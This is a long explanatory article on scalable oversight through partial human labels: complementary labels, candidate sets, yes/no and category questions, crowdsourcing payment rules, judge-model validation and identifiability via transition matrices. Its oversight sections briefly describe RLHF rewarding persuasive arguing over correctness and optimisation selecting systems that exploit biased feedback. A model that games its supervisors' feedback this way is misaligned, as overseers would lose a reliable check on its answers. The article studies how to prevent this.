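# Using Coarse or Set-Valued Human Labels to Oversee AI Systems

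## What partial labels are and why they are proposed for overseeing AI

A partial label is human feedback that narrows down the correct answer to a question without naming it. Machine-learning researchers have trained classifiers on such labels since the early 2000s. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes also using them to supervise AI systems on questions that no single human expert can answer.

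Suppose a multiple-choice question asks what is causing a patient's sudden chest pain and shortness of breath. The options are myocarditis (an inflammation of the heart muscle), pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), oesophageal spasm and panic disorder, each from a different medical specialty. The only correct answer is pulmonary embolism, and an AI system chooses it. A cardiologist who studies the case can say confidently only that the problem is not in the heart. Her judgement is consistent with the AI's answer, but it would be equally consistent with "panic disorder".

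### The kinds of label

An ordinary label names the one correct answer, as an exam key does. A candidate set lists several answers, one of which should be correct: "embolism or spasm". A complementary label names one answer as wrong, and this is what the cardiologist supplied. A coarse label names a broad category that contains the correct answer, say "a disease of the heart or lungs". The person who gives any of these is the supervisor. (Many technical papers keep the phrase "partial label" for candidate sets alone. The wider sense is handier, because the other two turn out to be candidate sets as well.)

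The complementary label "not myocarditis" leaves embolism, spasm and panic disorder as candidates. With K possible answers (here 4), a complementary label is therefore a candidate set of K−1 answers. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Partial-Label Learning Algorithms*, treat it as the special case in which every candidate set leaves out one answer. A coarse label becomes a candidate set once someone lists the answers in its category. A set of one answer is an ordinary label, and a set of all K answers is equivalent to having no label.

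If all four diagnoses were equally likely beforehand, naming the right one would convey log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information. The cardiologist rules out one of the four, which conveys log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits. If a gastroenterologist then rules out the spasm, that adds log₂(3/2), or about 0.58 bits, and a psychiatrist who rules out panic disorder adds a full bit. Together the three specialists supply all 2 bits and identify an embolism, although none of them can recognise one. Yin and colleagues make the general point that K−1 different complementary labels for a question with K options are equivalent to one ordinary label. With more options, more rejections are needed and the first one conveys less. One of their datasets sorts Japanese financial reports into 16 industries, and if those were equally likely, a first rejection would convey about 0.09 bits out of 4.

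Partial labels require a fixed list of possible answers, so that ruling one out leaves a definite set of others. Yin and colleagues accept this restriction and suggest reframing some open-ended tasks to fit it. For example, when an online service breaks, the possible answers are the parts of the service, and the engineers responsible for each part can say that the bug is not in theirs.

The candidate-set reading assumes that exactly one answer is right. A patient can have myocarditis and an embolism at once, and a record that lists both is a different kind of data, because every label in it is true. The reading also assumes that the set contains the right answer. If a cardiologist wrongly rules out a heart condition, the partial label is false, an error researchers call label noise.

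### Why training needs a competent judge

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot reliably judge unaided. It is needed because of how developers now train these systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that people rate highly. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program scores the output instead, either by comparing it with an answer key or by running the model's code against a set of tests.

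Both approaches assume that people can either tell good outputs from bad ones or, as Yin and colleagues note, build a verifier that does. Neither works for the diagnosis question. If the cardiologist sees two write-ups, one arguing for an embolism and one for panic disorder, she can state a preference. But on matters outside her field, her preference may reflect how well each write-up is argued, and training would then reward arguing well. An automatic verifier would need correct answers to check against, which nobody has.

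The problem should get worse as models improve. The speaker in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, observes that the limit on how hard a task humans can reliably evaluate does not rise as AI progresses, and expects RLHF to start failing once models pass that limit.

One response is to improve the judges. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers choosing and training judges more carefully, designing interfaces that make agents point out their important decisions, and having judges deliberate in a structured way. It concludes that these measures are probably insufficient because human judgement is fundamentally limited. With partial labels, judges answer a narrower question instead. The cardiologist knows whether the disease belongs to her own field, so she is asked that rather than to assess the case for an embolism.

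### Labels that cost too much and labels nobody can give

"Scalable oversight" covers two different problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses the term "scalable supervision" for the problem of supervising a system when its objective is "too expensive to evaluate frequently". *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. More money solves the first problem but does not obviously help with the second.

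Writers on both oversight and labelling tend to treat the cost of getting accurate labels and the difficulty of getting them as one problem. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes human supervision that can no longer keep up with the "volume or difficulty" of what models work on. Wang, Niu and Sugiyama (2026), in *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning*, call accurate labels "costly or impractical to obtain".

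If precise labels are expensive but obtainable, a developer using partial labels can buy a few hundred precise ones to check whether the cardiologist's rejections are correct and whether a model trained on them is any good. If nobody can give precise labels, the developer can't make these checks and has to take the assumptions about the supervisors on trust.

Much of the research on partial labels quietly lives in the first world. Wang, Wu and colleagues found that most designers of candidate-set algorithms tune them on a clean set of ordinary labels, although the problem, as its inventors defined it, supplies no such set. (They also asked the obvious question of why anyone who has clean labels would not train on them. In their pilot experiment, many of the algorithms did gain more that way.)

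The diagnosis example is closer to the expensive case than it looks, because a lung specialist would presumably recognise the embolism. Yin and colleagues rely on this kind of expertise. Their protocol sends each question to one randomly chosen specialist, who confirms or rejects the option from her own field. With four options, about one question in four reaches the right specialist and gets an ordinary label. The group can therefore produce precise labels that no single specialist could give for every question, though asking all four costs up to four times as much.

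It is harder when even the specialist responsible for the correct answer would not recognise it, such as a disease new to lung medicine or a research problem beyond the present state of a field. The other specialists' rejections might still be sound, but there would be no "yes" from any specialist to test them against.

The 2025 proposal includes no experiments on tasks that are truly beyond human experts. Yin and colleagues judged such tasks prohibitively costly to collect, so they took existing benchmarks and generated the complementary labels from the answer keys. This is a fair way to test the arithmetic, but it leaves open what real specialists would say about questions that are too hard for them.

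### Where the idea came from

The early papers on partial labels don't strongly support the usual account that the original motive was cost. Wang, Wu and colleagues, for example, give the usual account, describing the purpose of learning from candidate sets as cutting the cost of labelling in exchange for not knowing the true label.

Jin and Ghahramani gave an early formulation of the candidate-set problem in *Learning with Multiple Labels* (2002), and they had other reasons for studying it. Two assessors might disagree about an example, with no way to know which label, if either, was correct. Or the labels might form a hierarchy, as when biologists sort proteins into superfamilies and families, and some examples might be labeled only with the larger group. Jin and Ghahramani replaced each coarse label with the set of narrower labels it covers.

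Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), in *Learning from Partial Labels with Minimum Entropy*, gave almost the same example as the cardiologist's: a physician can sometimes rule out some diseases without being able to pinpoint the patient's illness. They argued that a set of possibilities is sometimes "a more faithful description of the true state of knowledge" than a single label. Hüllermeier and Beringer (2006), in *Learning from Ambiguously Labeled Examples*, gave a similar example from molecular biology, where researchers often don't know a protein's exact function but can definitely rule out some alternatives. In both examples, the labels are partial because nobody could give the exact label, not because a partial one saves money.

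*Learning from Partial Labels* (Cour, Sapp and Taskar, 2011) shows more clearly how partial labels can save labeling effort, because its candidate sets came with the data. A photograph's caption lists the people in the picture without matching names to faces, and a screenplay does the same for the characters in a scene. Cour and colleagues used screenplays and video of the television series *Lost* to train a system that named characters with a 6% error rate when choosing from 8 names and 13% when choosing from 32. They also noted that the earlier papers had reported results only on artificial candidate sets, made by adding wrong labels to ordinary datasets.

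Ishida, Sugiyama and two co-authors introduced complementary labels in a 2017 paper. Researchers have traditionally collected these labels to reduce annotation cost, as Yin and colleagues note.

Ishida and Sugiyama also wrote the oversight proposal with a third researcher. It appeared in October 2025 and then at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper presents its motive, overseeing AI beyond any single expert's competence rather than making labelling cheaper, as what separates it from earlier research on weak supervision. That seems a little generous, since experts who can rule out answers but not identify the right one have long appeared in this literature, as in the physician example from 2004. The new element is that the expert supervises a language model that may have more medical knowledge than she does, whereas the earlier papers used a small classifier that learned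 only from its labels.

### Two jobs for a partial label

Several other proposals address the same shortage of competent judges. In debate, AI systems argue for and against an answer and a human judge picks a side. The judge must still decide the whole question, whereas a cardiologist giving a partial label judges only her own part of it. Task decomposition splits a problem into pieces small enough for people to judge, while partial labeling keeps the problem whole and divides the supervisors by expertise. In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's full answers, including the errors, and is expected, if all goes well, to surpass them. Partial labeling requires less from the supervisor, in the hope that what she does say is true.

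None of these methods is established, so partial labels would not have to displace a standard technique. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* says it is unclear whether debate and related methods work for open-ended research tasks that are hard to supervise. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

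*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) divides the general problem into how people can train a model to find right answers they cannot work out themselves, and how they can check that a trained model does so. It criticizes existing work on scalable oversight for neglecting the training problem. Yin and colleagues claim that partial labels can help with both problems, since they can be used to check a model and to steer one.

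Checking here means estimating the model's accuracy, the share of questions on which its single answer is correct. One rejection reveals very little about one answer, but rejections over a thousand four-option questions reveal much more. A model that guesses blindly will pick the rejected option about a quarter of the time, and a perfect model never will. If the rejections fall evenly across the wrong answers, a simple formula can estimate accuracy from how often the model picks the rejected option.

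Steering means using the labels, or the accuracy estimate built from them, to change how the system behaves. For example, Yin and colleagues used scores computed from complementary labels to guide an automated search over ways of organising language models into a system.

Labels must meet a higher standard when they are used to steer a system than when they are used to check it, because a search through many candidates favours those that score well, whatever the reason. Suppose a hospital sends most of its hard cases to cardiologists, who rule out heart disease whenever it is absent. A system that never diagnoses heart disease will then seldom choose a diagnosis they have ruled out, whatever mistakes it makes about lungs and stomachs, and a search guided by those scores may well select it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* uses the term "feedback fidelity" for whether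 a reward keeps its intended meaning once a system is optimising against it.

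## Choosing what to ask supervisors, and how people answer

A hospital could ask the cardiologist from the earlier example to tick every diagnosis that might be right, name one that is wrong, say yes or no to a single diagnosis, or place the illness in a broad category. Her medical knowledge is the same each time, but the answers differ in how much information they give, how often they are false and how much they cost to collect.

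### How much one answer conveys

If a question has ten equally likely answers and the supervisor never makes a mistake, she conveys log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits by naming the right answer. If she ticks a set of s answers that are equally likely to be right, she conveys log₂(10/s) bits, which is 2.32 for a pair and 1 for a set of five. Naming a category that covers half the answers also conveys 1 bit. Picking out one wrong answer at random and marking it as wrong conveys log₂(10/9), or 0.15, bits.

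The two answers to a yes/no question convey different amounts of information, so we have to average them. If the asker picks one of the ten options at random, the supervisor says yes one time in ten, which conveys the full 3.32 bits. The other nine times she says no, which is a complementary label and conveys 0.15 bits. The average is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15, or 0.47 bits. This is about three times as much as a complementary label conveys, because the supervisor occasionally says yes.

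The table gives the same figures, in bits, for shorter and longer lists of options.

| What the supervisor does | 4 options | 10 options | 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the right answer | 2.00 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| Ticks two answers, one of them right | 1.00 | 2.32 | 5.64 |
| Says which half of the list holds the right answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Says yes or no to a random option | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
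| Names a random wrong answer | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

The types of question also differ in how many it takes, on average, to identify the right answer out of ten. It takes 3.4 category questions if each splits the remaining options as evenly as possible, and 5.4 yes/no questions about single options if the asker never repeats one. It takes nine rejections if each names a different wrong answer, but about 25 if supervisors name wrong answers at random, because later rejections mostly repeat earlier ones.

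However, a more detailed question yields more information only if the supervisor knows more than she could express in answer to a simpler one. If the hospital asked the cardiologist to tick every diagnosis that could be right, she would tick the three that don't involve the heart, which gives no more information than her rejection of myocarditis.

The assumption that all answers are equally likely also matters, and it usually fails once an AI system has proposed an answer. A yes or no to the proposal gives a full bit of information if the system is right half the time, and 0.72 bits if it is right 80% of the time. Both are more than the 0.47 bits from asking about a random option. But the proposal may lie outside the supervisor's field, in which case she can't judge it.

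### Asking for any wrong answer

For years researchers tested complementary-label methods only on labels that a program had generated. *CLImage* (Wang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) collected the first ones from people, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where workers do small online tasks for pay. For each photograph a program drew four class names at random, and the worker had to click one that was wrong. Three workers labelled each photograph, each choosing from a new draw of names, and earned three cents for every ten photographs. The photographs came from standard collections that already had reliable ordinary labels, so the researchers could count the mistakes.

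The workers named the true class as wrong in 3.93% and 5.19% of labels on the two datasets with ten classes, and in 2.80% and 3.21% on the two with twenty. The task itself keeps these rates low, because a worker who clicks blindly would make this error only one time in ten with ten classes, or one in twenty with twenty. Wang, Mai and colleagues report that their workers made 60.7% fewer errors than blind clicking would on CIFAR-10, a widely used ten-class set of small images of animals and vehicles. Workers who had given ordinary labels to CIFAR-10 images for a different dataset made 80% fewer errors than blind guessing would.

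A click can be wrong only when the true class is among the four names on screen, which with ten classes happens 40% of the time. An error rate of 3.93% over all labels is therefore about 10% of the cases in which an error was possible, compared with 25% for blind clicking. For the twenty-class dataset, the 3.21% error rate becomes 16% by the same calculation. If some clicks were blind and all the others were correct, 39% of clicks would have to be blind to produce the 3.93% rate, and 64% to produce the 3.21% rate. The real mixture is unknown, and some workers were probably careful and sometimes wrong, but a fair amount of blind clicking would be unsurprising at three cents for ten photographs.

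Errors at this rate remove most of the information in a rejection. If workers otherwise spread their choices evenly, a ten-class complementary label with 3.93% errors conveys about 0.04 bits instead of 0.15. The ordinary labels in the comparison had an error rate of about 18%, but if those errors fall evenly, each label still conveys about 2.1 bits, more than fifty times as much as the complementary label.

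The workers chose unevenly among the wrong answers. On CIFAR-10 they favoured "airplane" and "automobile". On ten classes from ImageNet they favoured "pizza" and "torch", which are easy to recognise, and avoided "cardigan" and "alp". Their choices also depended on the photograph. Given a picture of a vehicle, they tended to reject an animal label such as "bird" or "cat".

This is sensible when workers are asked for any wrong answer, because the answer furthest from the truth is the safest. CIFAR-10 has four vehicle classes and six animal classes. If workers always rejected a class from the other group, each label would reveal whether the photograph showed a vehicle or an animal. That provides 0.97 bits of information, six times as much as labels spread evenly over the wrong classes. But you could not distinguish a car from a truck, however many of these labels you collected. A researcher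 who wrongly assumed an even spread would also treat "not a cat" as weak evidence for every other class, including birds and dogs, when it would actually rule those out.

*Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (Mai, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces the skew deliberately. With 100 classes, a random rejection conveys 0.014 bits, and existing training methods learn almost nothing from it. The *CLImage* project had planned to label 100 classes but gave up for this reason. Mai and colleagues use the same four options for a whole group of similar images instead of drawing new ones for each image. If each class had its own fixed list and each name appeared on four of the 100 lists, a rejected name would leave four possible classes and so convey 4.64 bits. In their theoretical analysis, reducing the uncertainty that remains after a label also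 reduces a lower bound on the classifier's error rate. Accuracy on a 100-class collection rose from 6% to 46%.

However, most of that information comes from how the lists are assigned, not from the annotator. In the proof-of-concept version, the researchers used the true class to decide which list to show, so clicking blindly would have conveyed just as much as clicking with care. In the practical version, a pretrained image network sorts the images into clusters, each cluster gets a list, and a vision-language model does the clicking. The information there comes mainly from the clustering. That may be a fine way to label photographs cheaply, but in oversight the supervisor is there to contribute something the machines don't already have.

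### Asking yes or no

With a yes/no question, the asker chooses which option to ask about, so the supervisor can't favour options that are easy to reject. If the asker chooses at random and supervisors answer correctly, the rejections are spread evenly across the wrong answers. The protocol of Yin and colleagues, which sends each question to a randomly chosen specialist, has this advantage over the one in *CLImage*.

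Random yes/no questions also prevent supervisors from sticking to what they are sure of. A worker asked to name any wrong animal for a photograph of a cheetah can say "penguin", but a random yes/no question will sometimes be about "leopard". Yes/no questions therefore probably produce more errors per answer. *CLImage* has no yes/no condition to compare with, so we can only guess at the size of the effect.

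Yes/no questions are common in data labelling. Hu, Lipton and colleagues (2018) recount in *Active Learning with Partial Feedback* that the builders of ImageNet used an image search to gather likely pictures for each of 1,000 classes, then asked workers questions such as "Is there a Burmese cat in this image?" Asking workers to choose from a list of 1,000 names would have been impractical.

Hu and colleagues have a program choose each question based on earlier answers, and it can ask about a category or a single class. Every image starts with all classes as candidates. A "no" to "is it a dog?" removes all the dog breeds, and a "yes" removes everything else. After each answer, the program can ask about the same image again or leave it partly labelled and move to another. It periodically retrains a classifier on all the labels so far and uses its predictions to choose the next questions. For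 example, if the classifier already puts 99% of its probability on dog breeds, there is no point in starting with "is this an artificial object?"

A program can reasonably choose its next question to maximise expected information or to minimise the expected number of remaining candidates, and the two criteria can favour different questions. Suppose a classifier gives patient A a 90% chance of an embolism and patient B a 50% chance, with three other diagnoses still possible for each. Asking "is it an embolism?" yields an expected 1 bit for B, the most any yes/no question can yield, and only 0.47 bits for A, so the first criterion favours B. The expected number of diagnoses left after the question is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 for A and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 for B, so the second criterion favours A, and one question will probably settle that case.

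In the experiments, the second rule produced the best classifiers for a given number of questions. This goes against the usual advice in active learning (the study of which examples to label) to focus on hard examples. Hu and colleagues point out that a classifier learns less from easy examples, but they also take fewer questions.

For Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, a fixed scheme that split the classes as evenly as possible needed 827,000 questions to label everything exactly. Two of the adaptive rules needed 491,000 and 484,000, or under five questions per image, a reduction that Hu and colleagues put at 42%. If all 200 classes were equally likely, no scheme could average fewer than 7.6 questions per image, so the improvement comes from using the classifier's predictions to ask about likely answers first.

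A program, not a person, answered these questions by looking up the existing labels, and the "cost" is a count of questions, not of minutes or dollars. Human error would hurt this scheme badly, because the scheme never reconsiders a class that one answer has eliminated. If people got 3% of answers wrong, independently, then at 4.8 questions per image about 14% of the images would get a false label. The answers are also not a fair sample of the model's mistakes, because the model's own predictions determine which questions people answer. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the answers to check the model as well as to train it.

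Category questions are also easier to answer when the categories are familiar. Hu and colleagues observe that almost anyone can answer "is this an animal?", though the category is huge, while a question about a category of 500 random classes would be as hard to answer as naming the exact class. Medical specialties are familiar to doctors because hospitals already assign patients by them, but a category that an algorithm invented to split the remaining diagnoses in half probably would not be.

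### Letting people tick several answers

In theory, ticking every answer that could be right is the most informative kind of partial label. *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing* (Shah, Zhou and Peres, 2015) gives an example of the information a single choice loses. One worker thinks a photograph shows a cheetah or a leopard, and another thinks it shows a cheetah or a jaguar. If each must choose one, they may say "leopard" and "jaguar", and the right answer, "cheetah", gets no votes. If both tick their pairs, "cheetah" is the only animal on both lists. The idea is old in psychology. The paper cites Coombs, who proposed in 1953 that people taking a multiple-choice test should cross out all the answers they consider wrong.

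People who are allowed to select several answers often select only one. Wang, Wu and colleagues had ten Mechanical Turk workers label each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and let them select more than one class. The 502,190 sets they collected contain 712,109 labels, or about 1.4 per set. There are 209,919 more labels than sets, so at most 42% of the sets can contain more than one label, and at least 58% contain a single label.

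Wang, Wu and colleagues found that with only a few workers per image, the pooled sets often left out the true class. Many workers evidently should have included more classes than they did. Pooling all ten workers' answers reduces the problem, because one worker may include the class that another missed, but it also collects everyone's wrong guesses. One version of the dataset contains the pooled sets, and another keeps only the largest single set for each image. So many sets in the second version lack the true class that its makers treat it as a test for methods that tolerate false labels.

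This matters to anyone planning to collect candidate sets from supervisors, because a worker who ticks one box has given what looks like an ordinary label, with an ordinary label's chance of being wrong. Collecting ten opinions per item is also less affordable for specialist diagnoses than for photographs of frogs, where the cost is manageable.

### Paying for honest sets

Perhaps the workers hedged so little because nothing encouraged them to. A flat payment gives a worker no reason to tick a second box, but also no reason to avoid ticking them all. Shah and colleagues looked for a payment rule under which a worker earns the most, on average, by ticking exactly the answers she thinks possible.

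They proved that no such payment rule exists. A worker who is certain of "cheetah" must earn strictly more by ticking it alone than by adding "leopard", or she would have no reason to leave "leopard" out. But then a worker who gives "leopard" a one-in-a-million chance can also expect to earn more by leaving it out, although an honest set would include it.

Shah and colleagues get round this problem by assuming that people have coarser beliefs, so that a worker gives each answer either no chance of being right or a chance above some threshold ρ, such as 10%. They mix in a few "gold" questions, whose answers the employer already knows, and pay a bonus that depends only on those. The bonus starts at its maximum and shrinks by the fraction ρ for each unnecessary answer the worker ticks. It falls to zero if the worker's set misses the right answer on any gold question. Under the assumption about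 beliefs, this is the only rule that rewards honest sets while paying as little as possible to someone who ticks everything.

For example, suppose the bonus is 50 cents, ρ is 10%, and there are five gold questions with four options each. A worker who ticks every right answer and three extra boxes in total keeps 0.9³ of the bonus, about 36 cents. A worker who ticks every box makes 15 extra ticks and keeps 0.9¹⁵, about 10 cents. A worker who ticks only a wrong answer on one gold question gets no bonus.

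If workers do have finer beliefs, the rule still gives a predictable result. A worker should go down her list from the most to the least likely answer and tick each one as long as it makes up more than ρ of the total probability ticked so far. With beliefs of 60%, 35% and 5% and ρ at 10%, she ticks the first two and leaves out the third. Even if she is honest and her beliefs are accurate, her sets for questions like this will miss the right answer 5% of the time. The rule therefore produces smaller sets but adds some label noise, and the employer controls this tradeoff by choosing ρ.

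Shah and colleagues also give a simpler rule for an employer who wants every answer above a stated probability σ (below one half). Each tick costs σ, and a set that contains the right answer earns 1. Adding an answer with probability p raises the expected payment by p − σ, so it is worth ticking exactly when p is above σ. The rule doesn't require beliefs to be coarse, only that no belief is exactly σ. It seems the better choice for oversight, because whoever uses the labels knows that an unticked box was supposed to mean a probability below σ.

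Shah and colleagues tried the first rule on Mechanical Turk, with over 200 workers on each of three tasks: identifying languages, animals and textures. Workers ticked two or three options in more than 40% of responses. In all three tasks, the combination of set size and correctness differed significantly between workers paid under this rule and workers paid a fixed bonus. Nobody complained about the scheme. These results show that workers understood the interface and responded to the money, but the study left for later work whether the labels were better once combined.

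The gold questions are the weak point when the task is overseeing AI. If nobody can answer the hard questions, all the gold questions must be easier ones, and a specialist who notices the difference can hedge carefully on the easy questions and carelessly on the hard ones. Shah and colleagues mention payment schemes that don't need known answers, such as those that ask workers to predict one another's responses, but say these generally offer weaker guarantees.

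### When several verdicts are right

Much of the feedback that developers collect on language models consists of verdicts such as "toxic" or "helpful". A rater may tick both "toxic" and "not toxic" because the instruction is vague and she thinks both verdicts are reasonable, rather than because she is unsure. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They call the set of all verdicts a rater finds reasonable her response set.

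Guerdan and colleagues study judge models, language models that rate the output of other AI systems in place of people. Developers usually choose a judge by having people give one verdict on each item in a sample and seeing which judge agrees with them most. Guerdan and colleagues model a human rating in two steps. A rater first forms a response set, possibly with some error. Then, if the form allows only one verdict, she picks one from the set. Different raters and different judge models may pick in different ways.

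The second step loses information that adding more raters cannot restore. Suppose every rater thinks comment X could fairly be called either toxic or not toxic, and 80% choose "not toxic" when they must pick one. For comment Y, 80% of raters think it is plainly not toxic and 20% think it is plainly toxic. The single verdicts split 80 to 20 for both comments. If raters could tick every label they found reasonable, 100% would tick "toxic" for X and 20% for Y. A platform that wants to remove any comment that most raters could reasonably call toxic should remove X and leave Y, but it cannot distinguish the two from single verdicts. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that, even if raters make no errors, the response sets can be recovered from single verdicts only when the task leaves one reasonable verdict per item.

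A judge model that says "toxic" for comment X disagrees with 80% of the raters' single verdicts, even though all the raters consider "toxic" a reasonable answer. Developers who select judges by their agreement with single verdicts will tend to reject it in favour of one that happens to share the raters' habits in picking between reasonable answers. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges chosen in this standard way performed, in the worst case, 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets. The notes released with the code for *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* describe a case where the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked only fourth when raters had to give single verdicts.

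The remedy requires fairly few extra ratings. According to the notes to *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, about 100 items with both a single verdict and a response set are enough to estimate the response sets reasonably well for a larger collection that has only single verdicts. Hasty, error-prone response sets still give roughly the right ranking of the judges, because the raters' mistakes affect every judge's score, but they are less suitable for measuring how good a judge is in absolute terms.

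Response sets look the same as candidate sets in a spreadsheet, and a developer who confuses them will draw false conclusions. A candidate set contains one correct answer and others that the supervisor couldn't rule out, so more knowledge would shrink it. In a response set, every ticked answer is correct, and more knowledge might not change the set. The developer has to tell supervisors which kind to give, using an instruction such as "tick every answer that could turn out to be the correct one" for a candidate set or "tick every answer that you would accept" for a response set.

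### Matching the question to the supervisor

Partial labels appeal largely because they are thought to be easier to give, but surprisingly little research has measured whether they are. *Average-Case Active Learning with Costs* (2009), which treats labelling as a game of twenty questions where each question has a cost, says only that more specific questions "presumably" cost more. The researchers behind *CLImage* chose what to pay for labels, so the price isn't a measure of effort. The notes to *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* suggest that response sets may save raters effort on a simple form, where choosing between two acceptable verdicts takes thought, but may add effort on a long list of options. The notes call for more research. Anyone about to spend a lot of money on supervisors would do well to time a few dozen of them on each type of question first.

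Saving effort is a poor reason on its own to ask annotators to name a wrong answer. With ten options, an error-free ordinary label is worth about 22 random rejections, and it's hard to believe that rejecting "airplane" takes only 1/22 of the effort of recognising a frog. A better reason is that annotators sometimes can't pick the true class but can rule out others. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) describes a version for such tasks, in which annotators may exclude one or two classes out of many. The cardiologist is in this situation. She should be free to name what she can exclude, and whoever uses her labels should expect her to exclude heart disease far more often than anything else.

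A yes/no question about a randomly drawn option is more attractive for measuring a model's accuracy, because the asker controls which options come up and each yes supplies an ordinary label. This works only if the person asked can judge that option. A "can't tell" button would spare supervisors from guessing, but they would press it most often for the options closest to the truth, so the rejections would no longer be evenly distributed.

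Category questions work well for long lists of labels, where ruling out one label gives very little information, if supervisors already use the categories. The answers don't identify the correct label within a category, so a developer who needs to tell one lung disease from another must then ask a lung specialist.

Ticking every answer that might be correct suits a supervisor with some knowledge of the whole list, like a general physician who can narrow ten diagnoses to three. Ticking those three conveys 1.74 bits, more than eleven times as much as naming one wrong diagnosis. The Mechanical Turk workers were allowed to tick several classes but ticked 1.4 on average, so permission alone is not enough to get sets like hers. The instructions should specify how unlikely an answer must be before she leaves it out. If the developer has any questions with known answers, her pay should depend on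 how she answers them.

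## Checking whether the labels can determine the right answer

Even with unlimited answers to its chosen type of question, the hospital may never learn which diagnoses are right. If two possible sets of correct answers would lead supervisors to give the same partial labels in the same proportions, the hospital can't determine which set is real, however many labels it collects. Statisticians call a problem identifiable when unlimited data would single out one solution, which here is the classifier that gives every question its right answer. A developer can often check identifiability on paper before paying for any labels.

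### The transition matrix

The check starts from a table called the transition matrix. It has a row for each possible correct answer and a column for each possible partial label. Each cell gives the probability that supervisors produce that label when that answer is correct, so every row adds up to 1.

In one example, a question has three possible answers and supervisors reply with a pair of them. They always give {1,2} when answer 1 is correct and {2,3} when answer 3 is correct. When answer 2 is correct, they give each of these pairs half the time.

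| Correct answer | {1,2} | {2,3} |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | ½ | ½ |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |

These labels are all true, but their totals cannot distinguish a batch where answer 2 is always correct from an even mix of 1s and 3s, because the middle row is the average of the other two. Suppose that in a batch of 1,000 questions, answer 1 is correct for half and answer 3 for the other half. The hospital collects about 500 labels of each kind, as it would if answer 2 were correct for all 1,000.

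The tie disappears if every answer yields each of its two pairs half the time.

| Correct answer | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| 2 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| 3 | 0 | ½ | ½ |

The even mix of 1s and 3s now produces about 250, 500 and 250 of the three pairs, and the batch of 2s produces 500, 0 and 500. The hospital can also work backwards from the labels to the answers. Supervisors give {2,3} for half the questions where answer 1 is wrong, so the share of questions with answer 1 correct is 1 minus twice the share of {2,3} labels. A matrix that allows such a calculation for every answer is invertible. (This one also describes complementary labels with three options, since {2,3} is another way of writing "not 1".)

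*Lower-Bounded Proper Losses for Weakly Supervised Classification* (Yoshida, Takenouchi and Sugiyama, 2021) covers the general case. Working backwards from labels to answers requires at least as many kinds of label as there are answers, and no answer's row of label probabilities may be a weighted combination of the other rows. The paper proves that this condition is equivalent to identifiability when the developer cannot rule out any distribution of correct answers beforehand.

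### Looking at one question at a time

Totals don't show which question received which label. If the hospital asked many supervisors the same question and they answered independently, it could determine the right answer even in the first example. A question always labeled {1,2} would have answer 1, one always labeled {2,3} would have answer 3, and one that received both labels would have answer 2.

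*Learnability with Indirect Supervision Signals* (Wang, Ning and Roth, 2020) proves a general version of this. If every question has exactly one right answer and the developer knows the transition matrix, the labels can identify that answer as long as no two rows of the matrix are the same. In the paper's example, supervisors choose between two labels, giving the first with probability 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 depending on which of three answers is correct. The labels identify the answer because the rows differ, even though a matrix with three rows and two columns cannot be inverted.

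In practice a developer usually gets one label per question, and the classifier must pool labels from questions that look alike. This works if questions that look alike have the same answer. But if half the patients with some pattern of symptoms have disease 1 and half have disease 3, the labels for that pattern are the same as for a pattern that always means disease 2, so the classifier again can't distinguish the two cases.

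Even when the tie can be broken in principle, breaking it may take too much computation. Diakonikolas, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Query Hardness of Multiclass Linear Classification with Random Classification Noise*, study ordinary labels that are sometimes switched at random to another class, with probabilities the developer knows. The number of labels needed to learn a linear classifier grows only in proportion to the number of features and classes. But they prove that, with as few as three classes, no efficient statistical-query algorithm (one that learns only from averages over the data, as most standard training methods do) can reach the best possible accuracy. With 100 classes and only 1% of labels switched, such algorithms cannot efficiently beat random guessing.

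The proof uses a matrix in which one row is a mixture of the others, as in the first example above. It also uses data constructed to be as hard as possible, so real diagnoses or photographs may well be easier. Still, anyone who can choose what to ask supervisors should choose a question whose matrix is invertible.

### The ambiguity degree

A developer often doesn't know the transition matrix, and the probabilities may differ between questions that have the same answer. Cour and colleagues introduced a simpler quantity for candidate sets, the ambiguity degree γ. It is the highest probability, across all questions and wrong answers, that a particular wrong answer appears in a question's candidate set with the correct one. γ is 0 when every set contains only the correct answer, and 1 when at least one question has a wrong answer that always appears in its set.

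If supervisors reject one wrong answer at random from K options, each wrong answer stays in the set with probability (K−2)/(K−1), so γ is 2/3 with four options and 14/15 with sixteen.

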